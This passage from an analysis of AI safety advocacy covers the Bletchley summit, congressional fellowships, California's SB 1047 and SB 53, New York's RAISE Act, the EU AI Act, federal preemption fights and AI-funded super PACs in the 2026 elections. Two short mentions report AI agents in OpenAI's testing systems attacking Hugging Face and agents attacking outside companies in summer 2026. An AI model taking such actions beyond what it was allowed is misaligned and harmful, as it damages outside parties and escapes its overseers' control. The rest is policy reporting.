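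Sunak also hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. Like the ozone assessment of the 1980s, it gives governments a common account of the science, but makes no policy recommendations.

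Governments lost interest in AI safety fairly quickly. At the Paris summit in February 2025, economic opportunity had replaced safety as the main theme, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but two years after winning the election the party had not introduced a bill. The institute therefore still needs companies' permission to test their models.

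### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Chuck Schumer led the Senate's work on AI, and each of his three main lieutenants on the subject had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

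Many of these fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy incubated. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible host offices until both sides agree on a match. Horizon pays them for a year or two, usually at a base salary of $105,000. A 1970 law allows non-profits to cover the salaries of people working in government in this way.

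Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Many stay in government afterwards. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's claim that its programmes helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years.

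Laws that a fellow changed are much harder to find. The best candidate is the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks introduced it after hosting a Horizon fellow, but his office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act. In the same month, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after lobbying by the company's chief executive.

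Policies shaped by advice to the executive branch have proved just as fragile. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a forthcoming presidential action on AI. President Biden's executive order that month required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

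### California's veto and the narrower law that followed

California's SB 1047 was the community's most ambitious attempt at a law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Organisations can formally sponsor bills in California, and three sponsored this one: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

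The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have taken them to court if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). They would also have had to be able to shut down any model they controlled. The bill aimed to prevent uses such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

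Both houses of California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047 by large majorities, even though OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it. Anthropic first criticised the bill, won some amendments and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

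Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). The bill's sponsors called the veto a setback but claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

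Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend what California should do instead. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, co-led the group. It favoured transparency, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around its report. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, described the approach as "trust-but-verify". Encode AI sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a new safety group.

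SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It also starts work on a public computing cluster. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for disasters. An earlier draft included independent audits, but the final version doesn't.

The final amendments also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine costs any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The amendments removed whistleblower protection for contractors and let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they use only internally, though the state receives confidential summaries. Less than a year later,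 agents still inside OpenAI's testing systems attacked Hugging Face, so the concession on internal models covers some of the systems that most need scrutiny.

These cuts made the bill acceptable to much of the industry. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

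SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Like SB 1047, it therefore concentrates on the largest models, so Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 can't fully explain why he signed SB 53. The more important difference is that SB 53 requires much less of companies, and most of what it requires resembles what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already promised voluntarily. The law still makes those promises harder to abandon quietly, because a company that changes its safety plan must publish the new version and explain the changes.

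### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former software engineer, co-sponsored a version that passed the legislature in June 2025. That version would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Supporters kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained a new state office to oversee developers.

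In *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, Lima-Strong (2025) predicted that other states might use California's law as a template. Illinois took up its own bill, SB 315, in 2026. In Republican-led Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia also proposed a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. He withdrew it in 2026 but intends to reintroduce it, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

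The European Union has the strictest AI rules. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and hardly mentioned general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute and others argued that this would place the duties on small companies that used a model rather than on the developer that built it. The release of ChatGPT made this gap widely apparent. Even so, in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral.

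They lost most of that argument. The final act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, secure it against theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A code of practice, which Bengio and other experts helped write, explains how to comply and generally calls for outside evaluators to take part. Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still applies to the company.

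| Law | What supporters first sought | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, liability, ability to shut models down | Veto |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published plans, incident reports, fines up to $10 million | Much the same duties, with less disclosure and fines up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, fines up to $30 million | Published plans, incident reports, fines up to $3 million |
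| AI Act, European Union, 2024 | Binding duties on developers of general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, with fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Federal attempts to override the states

American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association of 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, argues that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules. It claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed.

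In 2025 the industry's allies came close to blocking state AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included the ban, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. AI safety groups had campaigned against the ban, but so had child safety organisations, musicians worried about imitations of their voices, state attorneys general and Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who forced the vote, was mainly concerned about children and artists. The ban would probably have failed even if the safety groups had not campaigned against it.

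*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second attempt at preemption in November 2025. When that stalled too, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws such as Colorado's act on discrimination by AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that critics deny the commission has the power to override state laws. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. The threat of a lawsuit can evidently change a state's law even if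 its legal argument is doubtful.

Congress has also considered a compromise. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law on advanced AI that would override some state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

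The White House accord of September 2026 gave the safety community part of what it wanted without a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Companies have already weakened voluntary promises when competition increased, and they could weaken this one too.

### Lobbyists and super PACs

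Established technology companies already had large lobbying operations in Washington. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. That covered every subject from taxes to app stores, but it was more than the $46 million Open Philanthropy granted for all AI safety work in 2023. The watchdog Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, though most of them also work on many other subjects and some represent hospitals or universities. By comparison, McAleese counted about 500 people worldwide in non-technical safety work.

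The contest moved into elections in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. In February 2026, Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the group planned to spend $125 million that year.

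Two former members of Congress founded Public First to oppose it. Public First Action, a non-profit, campaigns on policy and supports two political committees that donate to candidates, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence an election. The gifts can still help with elections indirectly, because a group that has $40 million for public education can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC, and other Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

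### The elections of 2026

The two networks' biggest fight was over Bores, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from election filings that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race.

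Bores's defeat showed state legislators that regulating AI could hurt their careers, but it also helped his side raise money. By 30 June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI employees protested so strongly about the race that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. Leading the Future is known to have spent $54 million, less than half of the $140 million in commitments it had once announced.

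| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races undecided |

(The figures date from shortly after election day. Public First supplied its own spending total.)

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future lost when it took a large risk, spending $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) calls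 this the AI groups' largest bet of the general election.

Some winners also disagree with the group that helped them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI rules. Public First can at least point to new House members with a record on AI rules, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI act.

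Public First's candidates may have won mostly because it was a good year for Democrats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan has since begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in force. Her version also adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

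None of this guarantees a federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House. Opponents of regulation only need to keep enough Republicans on their side to block a bill, which is much easier than building a majority.

### Why some efforts succeeded

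Expertise mattered most when governments had very little of it. Britain's taskforce and Horizon's fellowships both addressed a shortage, as did the epistemic communities Haas studied. But expert support didn't stop Newsom from vetoing SB 1047. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, but Li and other well-known computer scientists opposed it, so Newsom could choose which experts to believe.

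The safety community also did better with allies who had other concerns. KQED reports that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups backed SB 53. Labour groups joined them. The governors who defended state authority in November 2026 came from both parties, and PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* says they wanted to protect consumers, workers and children. Allies like these have members in every district, unlike a field of a few thousand specialists.

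Public opinion has moved the same way. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of this to anger over data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict. People who worry about electricity bills or jobs don't necessarily want tests for whether a model can escape its developers' control. A politician could satisfy many of them by blocking a data centre without regulating AI models.

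AI agents' attacks on outside companies in the summer of 2026 probably explain some of the momentum since then, but they can't explain SB 53 or the 99 to 1 vote, which came a year earlier. The explanation that the community wins rules that cost industry little fits the record better. In the United States, it has won rules that require companies to publish and report information, and lost most of those that would have made companies liable or stopped a release. The European Union is a partial exception, perhaps because most of the companies affected are foreign.

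### Does a small, wealthy group have too much say?

Politico's sources described the fellowships as a conflict of interest, and critics feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from regulating current harms. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress to write laws about itself. The fellowships' funders did have ties to the industry, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant and its main donors had invested early in Anthropic.

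Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets host offices decide what fellows work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policies. Horizon says it doesn't select fellows for their opinions, and some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. The offices chose these fellows, and the alternative source of free technical advice was often a company lobbyist.

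That defence is reasonable for the fellows but weaker for the system. A funder doesn't have to give instructions if applicants already tend to share its priorities. Fifteen congressional offices is a small share of 535, but several of the fellows worked for senators who were drafting AI laws in 2023. A better remedy would be for Congress to pay for its own technical staff, and Zwetsloot himself says that government needs this expertise permanently in-house.

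The laws the safety community supported have mostly not distracted legislators from more immediate problems, despite fears that they would. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a separate law on companion chatbots, prompted largely by harm to teenagers. Some of the same groups campaigned for both kinds of law.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation to hold back its competitors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports this criticism and the company's reply that its concern is sincere. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to Anthropic and largely spare small developers, so they are a poor way to keep out start-ups. Complying may still cost Anthropic less than it costs its large rivals, since Anthropic already did much of what the laws require.

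Supporters used to answer such charges by pointing out that the industry spent much more. That was a fair answer in 2023, but Public First has since outspent Leading the Future on elections. A stronger answer is that the policies are popular and that elected legislators voted for them, including many who received no money from either side. Public support doesn't remove the concern about who chooses which popular policies reach a vote. The shares that Anthropic's founders haven't pledged to charity are worth about $28 billion at the listing price, and 1% of that is more than twice what both networks together spent in 2026.
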